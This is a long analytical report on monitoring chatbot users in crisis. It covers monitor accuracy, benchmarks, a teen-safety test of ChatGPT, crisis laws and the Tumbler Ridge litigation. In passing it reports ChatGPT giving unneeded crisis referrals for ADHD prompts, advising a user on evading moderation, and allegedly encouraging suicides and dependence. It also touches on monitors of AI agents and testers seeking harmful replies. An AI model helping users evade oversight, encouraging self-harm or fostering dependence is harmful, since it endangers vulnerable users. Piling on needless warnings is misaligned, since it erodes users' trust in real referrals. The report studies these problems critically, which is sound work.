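| 1% | 1,350 | 9,985 | 12% |
| 0.1% | 1,350 | about 1,000 | 57% |
| 0.01% | 1,350 | about 100 | 93% |

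Better recall would barely improve precision. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, a monitor that caught all 1,500 people would still have a precision of only 13%. The original monitor would need a false-alarm rate of about 0.135% for half of its alarms to be correct. At that rate, a test with 1,000 harmless conversations would produce only one or two false alarms, too few to confirm the rate.

Doctors face the same problem when they try to predict suicide. *Machine learning algorithms and their predictive accuracy for suicide and self-harm* (Spittal, Guo and colleagues, 2025) combined 53 studies, covering 35 million records, of algorithms that predict who will die by suicide or need hospital treatment for self-harm. The algorithms' recall ranged from 45% to 82%, their false-alarm rate from 5% to 9%, and their precision from 6% to 17%.

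The researchers also calculated how a hypothetical algorithm would perform in different groups if it were ten times as likely to flag a real case as to flag anyone else.

| Outcome and group | Base rate over one year | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Suicide in the general population | 0.01% | 0.1% |
| Suicide after hospital treatment for self-harm | 2% | 17% |
| Further self-harm after hospital treatment for self-harm | 16% | 66% |

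Spittal and colleagues conclude that these algorithms are too inaccurate for screening or for deciding who should get treatment. Seyedsalehi and Fazel (2024), in *Suicide risk assessment tools and prediction models*, object to judging such models mainly by precision and argue that the right threshold depends on the clinical context. The right threshold for a chatbot also depends on context. In the earlier example, a 12% chance that an alarm was real justified a helpline link or a human review, but not a police visit.

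Published precision figures vary widely. *Meta-analysis of the strength of exploratory suicide prediction models* estimates that in cohort studies, which follow a group of people over time, 34 of every 35 predictions of suicide are false. But a review discussed in the editorial *Methods and interventions to predict and tackle suicide risk* found an average precision of 41% for a range of suicide-related outcomes.

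Some of this variation may come from how researchers choose their samples. Spittal and colleagues point out that many studies select about as many cases as non-cases, which makes precision look much higher than it would be in practice. In one study of children treated in emergency departments, 47% of the sample were cases and precision was 90%. With the same error rates and a base rate of 1.5%, precision would be about 14%. Testing a chat monitor on equal numbers of dangerous and harmless conversations overstates its precision in the same way.

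Chat monitors also have a different task from most clinical models, which predict what a patient will do over the following weeks or months. Detecting signs of suicidal planning in a conversation is easier, but a monitor that identified every such sign correctly could still predict poorly who will come to harm.

### What a filter test leaves out

Tests of content filters usually score only the filter's verdict on each separate text. A monitor that tracks people over time also needs tests of how quickly it raises an alarm, how often it flags the same person and what happens afterwards.

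Schirmer and colleagues measure delay as the fraction of a conversation that has passed before a correct alarm. They measure it from the start of the conversation, even if the danger appears much later. A delay of 40% means the alarm came at turn 8 in a conversation of 20 turns, but at turn 120 in one of 300. The average delay excludes missed cases, so a monitor that catches only obvious dangers can appear fast.

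*Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users* (2026) describes a test in which a language model rates the user's risk at every turn, on five levels from no risk to suicidal action. The model also rates whether each chatbot reply recognises the risk, partly recognises it or misses it. Researchers could get a better measure from these ratings by counting the turns between the first sign of danger and the first adequate response.

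False alarms add up when a monitor checks the same people repeatedly. With a weekly false-alarm rate of 1%, a million harmless users would generate about 520,000 false alarms in a year. If the errors were random, about 41% of those users would receive at least one. If the monitor made the same mistakes every week, only 1% would receive any, but each of them would receive 52. A crime novelist could easily be in that 1%. Because the weekly rate is the same in both cases, a company should also report alarms per person.

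The monitor with the highest recall may not prevent the most harm. Suppose one monitor identifies 90 of 100 people at risk and shows them a link that helps 1 in 30. Another identifies only 60 but prompts a friend to call them, which helps 1 in 5. The first helps 3 people and the second helps 12, before counting any harm from false alarms.

### Choosing a threshold

A company can decide how many false alarms it will accept and use Schirmer and colleagues' rule to find the threshold. Lower scores mean more danger, and a single score below the threshold raises an alarm, so the threshold depends only on the lowest score from each safe conversation in the labelled sample.

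If the sample contains *n* safe conversations and the threshold would flag *k* of them, the rule given earlier simplifies to

$$\frac{k+1}{n+1} \le \varepsilon,$$

where *ε* is the highest acceptable false-alarm rate. With 19 safe conversations and a limit of 20%, *k* can be at most 3. The company lists the lowest score from each conversation in order and sets the threshold at the fourth lowest, so that exactly three fall below it (assuming no ties). The limit applies to whole conversations, so it already allows for the monitor checking each one many times.

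A lower limit on the false-alarm rate requires a larger sample of safe conversations. For a limit of 0.1%, the company needs at least 999, and with exactly 999 the threshold cannot flag any of them. Schirmer and colleagues also describe a stricter version that keeps the rate within the limit for a chosen share of samples, not only on average. For 95% of samples, the minimum rises to about 3,000 conversations.

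If the company has a sample of unsafe conversations, it can use the same approach to limit missed cases instead, but this causes more false alarms. A better signal can reduce both kinds of error, but it may cost more to run. Schirmer and colleagues used a model's confidence in its own words, which is cheap to measure, to detect wrong solutions to maths problems. At a false-alarm limit of about 30%, this signal caught around half of the wrong solutions, while a separate checking model caught more than 90%.

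### One bad score or several weak ones

A monitor with a single threshold ignores a series of slightly worrying scores if none is low enough to trigger it. Schirmer and colleagues compared their method with e-valuator, which accumulates evidence. At turn *t*, it estimates how much more likely the scores so far would be in an unsafe conversation than in a safe one:

$$M_t = \frac{P(s_1,\ldots,s_t \mid \text{unsafe})}{P(s_1,\ldots,s_t \mid \text{safe})}.$$

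The basic version of e-valuator raises an alarm when this ratio reaches 1/*ε*. With a false-alarm limit of 20%, the ratio has to reach 5. Five independent scores that are each 1.5 times as likely in an unsafe conversation give a ratio of 7.6, which is enough for an alarm. The disadvantage is that developers have to train a classifier for each step to estimate the ratio.

*A Simpler Method to Monitor Models*, an article about the research, gives these approximate results for a false-alarm limit of 20%. Delay is the average share of the text that had passed before a correct alarm.

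| Material | Recall, single threshold | Recall, e-valuator | Delay, single threshold | Delay, e-valuator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths solutions by Mistral-7B | 80% | 80% | 35% | 40% |
| Maths solutions by Claude Haiku 4.5 | 75% | 76% | 40% | 49% |
| Harmful replies (FineHarm) | 99.5% | 99.5% | 14% | 14% |
| Conversations with testers seeking harmful replies | 32% | 54% | 26% | 55% |

Only the last row has conversations of several turns, and there e-valuator caught many more harmful cases than the single threshold did. The single threshold raised its alarms earlier on average, but the two averages cover different conversations. The danger may have appeared late in the extra cases that e-valuator caught.

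A 20% limit on the false positive rate is useful for comparing methods, but it would be far too high for a chatbot with many users. Among one million users with a base rate of 0.15%, it would allow almost 200,000 false alarms. With a recall of 32%, only about 1 alarm in 400 would be correct.

### Transcripts and simulated users

Researchers can easily test a monitor by running it on labelled transcripts and counting its errors. This is a good way to compare classifiers, but it cannot show whether an intervention would have changed the conversation, because the transcript stays the same whatever the monitor does.

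Simulated users can respond to an intervention. In *K-Bench* (Vowels, Vowels and colleagues, 2026), a language model played patients in 200 scenarios, with up to 20 turns in each conversation. The scenarios covered suicide, self-harm, domestic violence and substance misuse, and 40 involved no risk. *K-Bench* tested 33 chatbot models in 125 configurations, with various instructions and reasoning settings.

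| Score out of 100 | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| Overall | 81.2 | 99.0 |
| Combined risk | 52.4 | 96.1 |
| Clinical judgement | 77.0 | 100 |
| Risk exploration | 22.1 | 93.1 |

The combined risk score covers clinical judgement and risk exploration. GPT-5.5 had the highest overall score, and Claude Fable 5 had the highest combined risk score. Clinical judgement averaged 99.8 and risk exploration only 79.9, so the models differed mainly in how well they gathered the information needed to understand a danger. A model can be weak at this and still score high overall, because almost every model did well on supportive conversation.

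The language model GPT-4o judged the conversations, and its ratings matched the clinicians' consensus on 94.2% of items in a sample of 151 conversations, while pairs of clinicians agreed on 89.4%. A consensus smooths out individual errors, so the higher figure does not show that GPT-4o is a better judge than a clinician. Agreement was also easy on some items because nearly every chatbot passed them. On the severity of suicide risk, GPT-4o matched the consensus 77.5% of the time, and pairs of clinicians agreed 65.7%.

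Vowels and colleagues found that the simulated patients' language overlapped substantially with that of real people, but the real conversations came from studies that excluded people at risk. The comparison therefore does not show that the simulated patients talk like people in crisis. GPT-4o also played the patients, so any of its blind spots could affect both the conversations and the scores.

Other benchmarks are narrower. Vowels and colleagues describe the current version of VERA-MH as 90 simulated conversations about suicide risk, tested on models from three providers. SIM-VAIL tests nine chatbots with 30 deliberately difficult user profiles, and each conversation ends after ten turns or when the chatbot fails. K-Bench keeps its working test materials private so that developers cannot train models on them. All three test chatbots' replies, so to measure a monitor's recall and false-alarm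 rate, a developer would have to run it on similar conversations.

### Testing ChatGPT for Teens

Testers can use test accounts to check a finished product, including its classifiers, human reviewers and alerts. The Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens* reports such a test. The institute is part of Common Sense Media, a US nonprofit that promotes the sensible use of digital media. Its testers sent more than 4,000 prompts, about half before the product's launch in August 2026 and half afterwards.

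To find out what triggers an alert to a parent, the testers created more than a dozen free accounts with no chat history and linked each to a parent's account. They posed as four teenagers in crisis and talked explicitly about suicide, self-harm or disordered eating. The sessions lasted from less than five minutes to an hour, and none led to an alert.

The only alerts came from two accounts that testers had used for weeks to discuss sensitive topics.

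| | Account used before launch | Account used after launch |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | 990 | 450 |
| Prompts that warranted a crisis resource | 541 | 251 |
| Alerts to a parent | 2 | 2 |
| Delay | 3 hours and 3 days | Within an hour |

*ChatGPT's Teen Safety Test Triggered Just Two Parent Alerts Across 450 Prompts* (Tech Times UK, 2026) emphasises the small number of alerts. One alert can reasonably cover many messages, so two alerts from 251 prompts do not amount to a recall of 0.8%. It is more worrying that OpenAI sent no further alerts as the conversations continued, and that the alerts did not show when the conversation had taken place.

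The institute also tested whether ChatGPT referred teenagers to sources of help. Three psychiatrists decided in advance that 201 of the institute's 390 mental health prompts warranted a crisis resource. This table shows how ChatGPT responded to those 201 prompts.

| Reply included | Before launch | After launch |
|---|---|---|
| A crisis hotline | 33% | 23% |
| A specific kind of professional | 68% | 58% |
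| Any hotline, professional or medical resource | 77% | 74% |
| Encouragement to involve a trusted adult | 87% | 94% |

After the launch, ChatGPT missed 26% of the warranted referrals. With 201 prompts, chance could easily explain the three-point drop in referrals of any kind, but is less likely to explain the ten-point drop in hotline referrals. The institute notes that OpenAI could also have changed the underlying model between the two tests, so the results do not show that the teen version caused either drop.

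The psychiatrists thought none of the 30 prompts about ADHD warranted a crisis resource, but ChatGPT provided one in reply to 27 of them. The institute warns that teenagers may stop reading referrals if they often get unnecessary ones.

ChatGPT also asked fewer questions after the launch. The share of its replies to the 201 prompts that contained at least one question fell from almost all to 13%. When a chatbot doesn't ask whether a teenager is safe, it misses a chance to get information about their state.

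ChatGPT generally refused to help with self-harm or disordered eating, and the clinical reviewers thought much of its advice was sound. A content filter could have passed many of the unsatisfactory replies, because the problem was what they left out.

OpenAI says the test does not accurately reflect how its safeguards work in practice. *Not safe for kids* (Fried, 2026) reports that OpenAI's own larger-scale data show an increase in hotline resources displayed to users under 18, but gives no figures. If the total number rose, the increase could reflect more teenagers using ChatGPT or raising these subjects.

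Common Sense Media receives money from OpenAI and other technology companies, including some whose products it evaluates (ABC News, *Some guardrails on ChatGPT for Teens don't work as promised*, 2026). The institute says it has complete editorial independence. It let OpenAI check a draft for factual errors but gave the company no say over the findings. OpenAI's money is unlikely to explain such a harsh verdict, because it would give the institute a reason to be lenient.

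### Why were there no alerts?

OpenAI's main explanation is that most of the testing may have finished before the parental controls were active, according to an Associated Press story on the ABC News site. The company checks a parent's identity before linking the accounts, which can take several hours. Tech Times UK reports that OpenAI has committed to sending alerts in less than an hour once the accounts are linked.

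After the test, OpenAI told the institute that alerts work only once accounts have been linked for about three hours. The institute checked its records and found that only some of the accounts had been linked that long. None of the accounts produced an alert, so if the three-hour figure is right, the delay cannot explain every case.

The institute thinks alerts depend more on a history of sensitive conversations than on the severity of a single one. This would explain the results, but the accounts that produced alerts had paid subscriptions, while the new ones were free. Those paid accounts also sent hundreds of crisis messages, which gave even a monitor with no memory many more chances to raise an alarm.

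The strength of the evidence about recall depends on how many new accounts had been linked for long enough, which the institute does not give. If there were six, a monitor with 50% recall would miss them all only about 2% of the time, but one with 20% recall would do so about 26% of the time. The result would then be strong evidence that the monitor was unreliable, but not that it never worked for new accounts.

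A better test would link all the accounts a week in advance and give them the same type of subscription. Half would have a history of ordinary schoolwork and half a history of crisis conversations, and all would then send the same new messages. A difference in alerts between the two groups would show that history affected the alerts.

The institute's test of age prediction, in which adult accounts never moved to the teen version, may also have been too short. The testers used those accounts for only seven days, and Fried reports that OpenAI can take up to two weeks to predict a user's age. OpenAI says it gives users some extra protection in the meantime.

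The institute says that some mental health apps for teenagers phoned a parent or guardian within 15 minutes of similarly explicit messages. Serious cases are probably more common among users of those apps, so the same monitor would have higher precision there than in ChatGPT. This could justify faster calls from the apps, but it would not justify ignoring an hour of explicit statements.

### Comparisons before and after a change

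After updating ChatGPT in autumn 2025, OpenAI estimated that replies falling short of its standards had become 65% less common in conversations about suicide and self-harm, and about 80% less common in conversations showing emotional reliance. It also reported that the share of replies meeting its standards rose from 77% to 91% on a test of more than 1,000 difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm.

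These results show that ChatGPT behaved more as OpenAI intended, but not whether fewer users harmed themselves. OpenAI defined the standards and made the measurements itself. It warns that later figures may not be directly comparable because its methods will change.

Evidence about users' behaviour also needs a comparison group. 凤凰网's *OpenAI首份青少年报告* (2026), a Chinese article based on a Reuters report, describes OpenAI's first report on teenagers' use of ChatGPT. Nearly half of the teenagers who received a reminder to take a break paused or ended the chat within five minutes. OpenAI presents this as a sign that its measures work, but many of them might have stopped anyway. If, for example, 40% of teenagers in similar chats paused or ended them within five minutes without a reminder, the reminder would account for less than 10 percentage points.

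The reminders also seem to be rare. The Youth AI Safety Institute's testers received two in nearly 2,000 prompts, both in chats with more than 150 messages. They received none during three-hour sessions in which they sent close to 400 prompts across several chats. This suggests that ChatGPT tracked the length of each chat rather than the total time a teenager spent using ChatGPT.

### Does monitoring reduce harm?

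Experiments show that monitoring AI agents can prevent harm in test environments. Ning and colleagues' monitor, for example, reduced attackers' success rate against one agent from 60% to 6%. Researchers can check whether an agent sent a file to the wrong place much more easily than they can find out what a person did after closing a chat.

The evidence on people in distress does not show that monitoring made real users safer. Vowels and colleagues scored conversations with simulated patients, OpenAI measured ChatGPT's replies, and the Youth AI Safety Institute counted alerts and referrals.

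A randomised trial could provide that evidence. Researchers would randomly assign users to different forms of monitoring, so that the groups were similar at the start, and then compare what happened to them. They should measure outcomes with data from outside the chat, such as hospital records, because a user who stops talking to the chatbot may have got better or may have given up on it.

Such a trial would have to be large. Suppose 2% of flagged users would normally need hospital treatment for self-harm during the study, and a new intervention reduces this to 1.5%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, researchers would need about 10,800 flagged users in each group. The monitor that catches 1,350 real cases also raises 9,985 false alarms, so most of the participants it flagged would not be at risk, and the trial would probably have to be even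 larger.

Researchers could not ethically withhold all help from people who seemed to be in danger, but they could give everyone a helpline link and randomly offer some people a further intervention, such as a call from a trained counsellor. A company introducing a new alert gradually could choose at random which regions got it first. Both designs would measure the benefit of the additional help, but not the effect of having no monitor at all.

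## Privacy, law and responsibility

The privacy argument against monitoring user state has three premises. First, to assess whether someone is suicidal, deluded or underage, a monitor must infer facts that many people would tell only a doctor or a close friend. Second, those inferences can be wrong, and a company can reuse them for other purposes. Third, people who expect to be watched may stop asking for help. The argument applies much less to a content filter, which checks only the message.

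### Sensitive guesses and who reads them

The first premise is hard to dispute. In the example of one million users, a monitor with a false-alarm rate of 1% would wrongly flag almost 10,000 people as possibly suicidal. Each flag is a guess about someone's mental health, even if nobody acts on it.

A company can respond by narrowing what the monitor looks for. OpenAI limits its safety summaries to suicide, self-harm and harm to others, so they should contain nothing about a user's debts or unusual beliefs. But such summaries would probably have missed Allan Brooks, whose delusion was about mathematics.

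There is good evidence that strangers read private chats for reasons unrelated to safety. In *Inside 'Project Lily'*, written for the news site 404 Media, Cox (2026) reported that OpenAI was hiring hundreds of contractors to read real ChatGPT conversations. The contractors summarise what the user wants and rate possible replies, and OpenAI uses the ratings to improve the chatbot. This work is separate from the review of conversations that suggest danger, although the contractors are instructed to escalate possible safety concerns.

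The contractors do not see usernames, and OpenAI first runs the conversations through software that removes personal details, though the company acknowledges that it can miss some. Contractors also sometimes get a summary of the user's "memories", which describes earlier uses of ChatGPT and may include where the person lives. Information kept to help a chatbot remember someone can therefore reach people doing a different job. A company could forbid that kind of reuse for safety notes with little effect on detection, since monitoring doesn't require training the next model on those notes.

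Courts can also make records public. In December 2026 a US federal judge, Jacqueline Scott Corley, ordered the release of court papers quoting ChatGPT's conversations with Jesse Van Rootselaar, who had killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, that February. According to The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026), OpenAI had cited the police investigation, the province's privacy law and the Stored Communications Act, a US law that restricts the disclosure of electronic messages. Corley found that OpenAI had not shown that the act applies to ChatGPT. She allowed narrow redactions, and the parties still had to discuss the complete logs. Her ruling was about whether to seal court papers, and nobody in British Columbia had claimed a privacy interest in the case, so it does not settle what protection an ordinary user has.

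Deleting notes early limits both kinds of exposure. To estimate the cost, suppose that the gap between a warning sign and the later conversation where it matters averages *m* days and follows an exponential distribution, in which short gaps are the most common. A note kept for *T* days is then still available in a share of cases equal to

$$1 - e^{-T/m}.$$

Assuming an average gap of 20 days, which is an invented figure, the monitor would still have the note in 30% of cases if the company kept notes for a week, 78% if it kept them for 30 days and 99% for 90 days. Keeping them for years would add almost nothing. A company that measured the real gaps could choose a limit this way and publish its reasons.

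### Would people stop confiding?

Sophie Rottenberg, a 29-year-old health policy analyst, told ChatGPT about her suicidal thoughts for months before she died in February 2025. NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) reports that her parents, best friend and therapist did not know. Vaile Wright of the American Psychological Association told NPR that many people feel they would burden others with their troubles, and that a chatbot is free and always available and does not judge.

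Her case suggests that people confide in chatbots partly because the conversations are private, or appear to be. That privacy can also be dangerous. ChatGPT recommended the 988 crisis line, but what she wrote did not reach anyone who could have called or visited her.

Many users probably don't expect humans to read their conversations. Some of the prompts that Cox examined asked ChatGPT to keep the content to itself, and a person who works with the prompts doubted that users imagine a contractor analysing their conversations. This evidence about users' expectations comes from very few people, and it doesn't show how many users would withhold information if they knew about human review. Researchers could test this better by telling a random group of users about the review and comparing what they disclose with what other users disclose.

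The benefit of monitoring depends partly on how many people it discourages from confiding. Suppose 100 people at risk confide in a chatbot, a monitor identifies 90 of them, and an intervention helps 1 in 5 of those, or 18 people. If monitoring causes 20 of the 100 to stop confiding, the monitor identifies 72 of the remaining 80, and the intervention helps about 14. The 20 who stop also lose any benefit they were getting from the conversations.

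Asking for consent is the best answer to this objection, because users who choose monitoring know about it and others can speak freely. But if only 10% of people at risk sign up, a monitor with 90% recall will detect only 9% of those at risk. Aggregate analysis, such as Skumanich and Kim's framework, protects privacy but cannot help any particular person in danger. A company could show helpline links to everyone whose messages mention suicide, without keeping a record, and ask for consent before it stores notes or contacts anyone.

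### Crisis rules in California and New York

Lawmakers can regulate what an AI produces, how a company designs it, or how the company responds to a user in danger. Just Security's *Grok, Deepfakes, and the Collapse of the Content/Capability Distinction* distinguishes the first two as content rules and capability rules. Content rules deal with outputs, for example by requiring a platform to remove an image, while capability rules limit what the system can do. A duty to refer a suicidal user to a helpline fits neither category because it concerns the user.

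California's law on companion chatbots, *Senate Bill No. 243* (California Legislature, 2025), has been in force since January 2026 and combines all three approaches. A company may offer a companion chatbot only if it maintains a protocol for preventing the chatbot from producing content about suicide or self-harm. The company must publish details of the protocol, which must include referring users to crisis services if they express suicidal thoughts. It must also remind users it knows are minors, at least every three hours, to take a break.

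The law covers systems that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over several interactions. It exempts bots used only for purposes such as customer service or technical help. ChatGPT has many uses, so a court could well treat it as a companion chatbot, at least for users like Rottenberg, who had set it up as a therapist called Harry.

New York's law took effect in November 2025. New York State Senate's *Prohibitions and requirements* (2025) requires companies to make "reasonable efforts" to detect and address expressions of suicidal thoughts or self-harm, including by referring users to crisis services. Companies must also remind every user at least every three hours that they are not talking to a human.

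Both states regulate how a company responds to what a user expresses. A company could probably meet the detection duty with a classifier that reads messages. Neither law requires it to estimate whether a user is becoming dependent or deluded, or to notify a relative or the police. California requires "evidence-based methods for measuring suicidal ideation", but the Daily Journal, a legal newspaper, points out that the law includes no guidance on what those are. Trained raters disagree about which messages indicate a crisis, so two companies could use defensible methods and report very different numbers.

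California and New York also enforce their laws differently. Californians harmed by a violation can sue for their losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. In New York, only the attorney general can enforce the law. *New York's AI Companion Safeguard Law Takes Effect* (Mitrani) gives the maximum penalty as $15,000 a day.

### China's rules on emotional state

China's rules on human-like AI services, which took effect on July 15, 2026, go much further in requiring companies to consider the user's state. They cover services that provide continuing emotional interaction by imitating a person's character and way of communicating. They exclude customer service, work assistants and similar tools that do not provide such interaction.

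The full text, which the law firm City-Yuwa translated in シティユーワ法律事務所's *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026), sets duties at increasing levels of concern:

| What the company discovers | What it must do |
|---|---|
| Signs of excessive dependence or addiction | Remind the user prominently that the replies come from AI |
| Extreme emotional swings | Generate calming replies and encourage the user to seek help |
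| A clear threat to life or health, or a major financial loss under way or already suffered | Provide help and promptly contact the user's guardian or emergency contact |

Companies must also remind users about their screen time after every two hours of continuous use. They may not make dependence or the replacement of social contact a goal of the service, or flatter users so much that it causes dependence and damages their real relationships.

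China's duty to contact someone differs from OpenAI's Trusted Contact feature, which users opt into and which requires human review before any alert. Chinese companies must ask every user for necessary details such as an emergency contact. The draft rules required companies to pass suicide and self-harm cases to human operators, according to Geopolitechs' *What's in China's first drafts rules to regulate AI companion addiction?*, but the final article on emergencies does not mention this step. The duty applies only when the danger is clear, which should reduce false alarms, but software that contacts families without a human check is still likely to alarm some of them for no reason.

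The rules also limit what companies can do with the data. Users can copy or delete their chat history. Companies need consent or a legal basis to share interaction data, and separate consent or a legal basis to train models on sensitive personal information. The maximum fine is only 200,000 yuan (about $30,000), for violations that endanger life or health and cause harm. The power to suspend a service is probably a stronger deterrent.

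### European rules on manipulation and emotion

The EU AI Act bans AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's decisions in ways likely to cause significant harm. It also bans systems that are likely to cause such harm by exploiting vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a person's social or economic situation. These rules cover a system's design and effects, and the Act does not require chatbots to look for users in crisis. A chatbot that agrees too readily might lead a user into a ruinous investment, but a court would still have to decide whether flattery that emerged from training counts as a manipulative technique.

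The act defines emotion recognition as inferring emotions or intentions from biometric data, such as a face or a voice. The definition therefore covers a monitor that infers distress from a user's voice, but not one that infers it from typed words. The user may care little about this difference, since the inference is the same. The act bans emotion recognition at work and in education, except for medical or safety reasons, and treats most other uses as high-risk.

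The EU's AI Act requires that people be able to understand, override and stop high-risk systems. Amendments made in July 2026 delayed these human oversight duties. AKOS, Slovenia's communications regulator, says the rules for the group of high-risk systems that includes emotion recognition will apply from December 2, 2027. The amendments also ban AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent, starting on December 2, 2026. These bans target a system's ability to produce certain content.

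The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) regulates the monitor more than the chatbot, because it treats data that reveal a person's physical or mental health as a special category. Companies may not process such data unless an exception applies. One exception is explicit consent. Another is protecting someone's life, but only if the person is physically or legally unable to consent, and most chatbot users are able to. Wanting to help is therefore not a sufficient legal basis for a company to assess the suicide risk of all its European users. An opt-in feature is easier to justify.

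The GDPR may change. White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that EU governments agreed in October 2026 to keep the existing definition of personal data and add standards for pseudonymised data, in which codes replace names. The changes are not yet law because the governments still have to negotiate with the European Parliament.

| Law | Status in December 2026 | Rules on content | Rules on design | Rules on the response to a user |
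|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 243 | In force, with annual reports from July 2027 | Suicide and self-harm content | AI disclosure, breaks for known minors | Crisis referral |
| New York companion law | In force | None on suicide content | Reminders that the user is talking to AI | Detection and crisis referral |
| China's rules on human-like AI | In force | A long list, including encouragement of self-harm | No aim of creating dependence, two-hour reminders | Calming replies, help, emergency contact |
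| EU AI Act | Manipulation bans in force, most high-risk duties delayed | Bans on systems that make certain sexual images | Manipulation, emotion recognition, human oversight | No crisis duty |
| GDPR | In force, with changes under negotiation | None | Limits on the data a monitor may use | Access, correction and some rights to contest decisions |

### Does detecting danger create a duty to act?

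Under American common law, people generally have no duty to protect strangers from what someone else might do, but some relationships create one. In *Tarasoff* (1976), the California Supreme Court held that a therapist who determines, or should have determined, that a patient poses a serious danger of violence must take reasonable care to protect the intended victim.

OpenAI argues that it has no "special duty to warn as a psychotherapist" does when a patient seriously threatens an identifiable person, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits* (2026). The argument is partly persuasive, because a therapist has met the patient and has clinical training, while OpenAI has hundreds of millions of users and works from the text in their accounts. The difference is smaller once trained staff have read a conversation and discussed calling the police.

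A duty based only on what a company knows would also give it a reason not to look for threats. With no duty, a company could detect a threat and ignore it. A duty to run a reasonable monitoring system would avoid both problems by requiring the company to look for serious danger, review alarms within a set time and record why it did or didn't act. A court could then judge those decisions by the evidence available at the time, without treating every missed case as negligence.

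Even with such a duty, the threshold for calling the police would be hard to set. *Before Tumbler Ridge, Reporting Suggests OpenAI Made a Choice*, by Edelson, the law firm representing many of the plaintiffs, says OpenAI told the *Globe and Mail* that too many referrals could distress young people if officers arrived unannounced. That is a serious concern, as is the risk of violence during a police visit. But OpenAI also has an interest in avoiding bad publicity, which is a reason for someone outside the company to check how it decides.

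### Tumbler Ridge

In June 2025, about eight months before the attack, OpenAI's software flagged Van Rootselaar's account. Staff reviewed the account and banned it but did not tell the police. About two weeks after the attack, OpenAI's vice-president of global policy wrote to Canada's AI minister that the company had not identified the "credible and imminent planning" that its rules required for a referral (O'Leary, 2026).

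Van Rootselaar then opened a second account. OpenAI had a system for spotting banned users who return, but it found the account only after the police released her name.

According to the letter, OpenAI had brought in mental health, behavioural and police experts several months earlier and made its referral criteria more flexible, since a user planning violence may not mention a target, means and time. After the attack, the company promised a direct contact for Canadian police, better detection of returning users and regular reviews of the thresholds its software uses. O'Leary wrote that if OpenAI discovered the June 2025 account under the new rules, it would refer the account to the police.

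The old criteria could miss many people who were planning an attack. Suppose that 60% of such people mention a target, 70% the means and 40% the time, and that these are independent. A rule that required all three would catch only about 17% of them. Relaxing the rule would catch more, but it would also send police to more people who were writing fiction or venting anger.

OpenAI had begun to loosen its criteria before the attack, so a fresh review of recently banned accounts might have led it to contact the police in time, depending on how much the criteria changed later. Companies that change a threshold should consider applying the new one to old cases, which they can only do if they have kept the records. The earlier calculation does not include this disadvantage of short retention.

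### Allegations and defences

The victims' families, survivors and the province of British Columbia have sued OpenAI in California. In *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety*, Bond (2026) describes 30 suits filed in September by people who were at the school, after families filed seven in April. The plaintiffs accuse OpenAI of negligence and of aiding and abetting the attack. An April suit also alleges that OpenAI knowingly released a defective product (Michigan Public, 2026).

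The facts that OpenAI accepts are narrower than the claims against it.

| OpenAI accepts | The plaintiffs allege | OpenAI's answer |
|---|---|---|
| It flagged and banned the first account and did not tell police | Its safety team found a credible threat and recommended telling them | The account did not meet the referral threshold at the time |
| It considered a referral | Executives responsible for public relations overruled the team | Political and public relations factors played no part |
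| The shooter opened a second account | OpenAI failed to act on it | It did not know about the account until after the attack |

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has apologised for not alerting the police. An apology does not establish a legal duty to report, and the plaintiffs would generally also have to show that a report eight months before the attack would probably have prevented it.

OpenAI also defends how ChatGPT behaved. According to 凤凰网, the company says ChatGPT refused Van Rootselaar's requests more than 1,800 times and recommended professional help more than 500 times. The company also says the plaintiffs quote her conversations selectively. *Mother Jones*, an American magazine, had reported that ChatGPT advised her on how to avoid OpenAI's moderation.

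The number of refusals can support either side. It shows that the model often declined, but not how often it complied. However, 1,800 refusals to one person are also a pattern that a monitor tracking her over time could have detected, even if many of the requests had nothing to do with violence. Each refusal may have been correct even though the overall response to her was inadequate.

By early December 2026, no court had decided whether OpenAI was liable. In September, Weichel (2026) reported in *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits* that the company had also argued the cases belong in British Columbia, where the witnesses and records are.

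Similar arguments appear in a suit over a 2025 shooting at Florida State University. OpenAI says it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn (Law360, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*). The parties also disagree about whether the First Amendment shields the company (Law360, *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*). That defence fits a claim about ChatGPT's words better than a claim that OpenAI failed to act on a warning sign.

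Bond counted more than 30 earlier suits against AI companies over suicides, shootings and other harm to or by chatbot users. Many of the families who sued, including Adam Raine's parents, claim that a chatbot encouraged or supported a suicide. Florida's attorney general sued OpenAI in June 2026 on different grounds, alleging that the company marketed ChatGPT as safe, including for children, and failed to warn that it could be dangerous. Florida could win on what OpenAI told customers even if a court found that the company had no duty to monitor them. OpenAI says it has strengthened its safeguards.

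### Who defines harm and who checks the monitor?

OpenAI did not report the Tumbler Ridge account to the police because it fell below a threshold the company had set. OpenAI later changed the threshold with advice from experts it chose. Lawmakers can set such limits more openly, but a government can also define harm too broadly. China's rules ban encouragement of self-harm in the same article that bans content contrary to "core socialist values". A monitor built to detect despair could also be used to detect dissent, so a law that requires monitoring should list the dangers to monitor for and forbid other uses.

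People agree most easily about extreme cases. Just Security argues that regulators acted quickly against AI-generated sexual images because almost everyone already agreed they were harmful. People don't agree on how much reliance on a chatbot is too much, and a user may reasonably reject the company's answer.

An earlier version of California's SB 243 would have required regular audits by an independent third party, according to a California Legislature analysis. Self-reporting replaced the audits, according to a later analysis. From July 2027, companies must report how many crisis referrals they issued and describe their protocols, without personal information about users. The number of referrals does not measure recall, which is the share of actual crises that a system detects.

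China gives officials more access. A company must assess how well it identifies and responds to users in extreme situations, both before launching a service and when the service reaches 1 million registered users or 100,000 monthly users. Provincial authorities review the assessment reports every year and can inspect a company that has not done the assessment properly. This oversight is stronger, but the company still does the testing, and the government that inspects it has its own interest in what people say.

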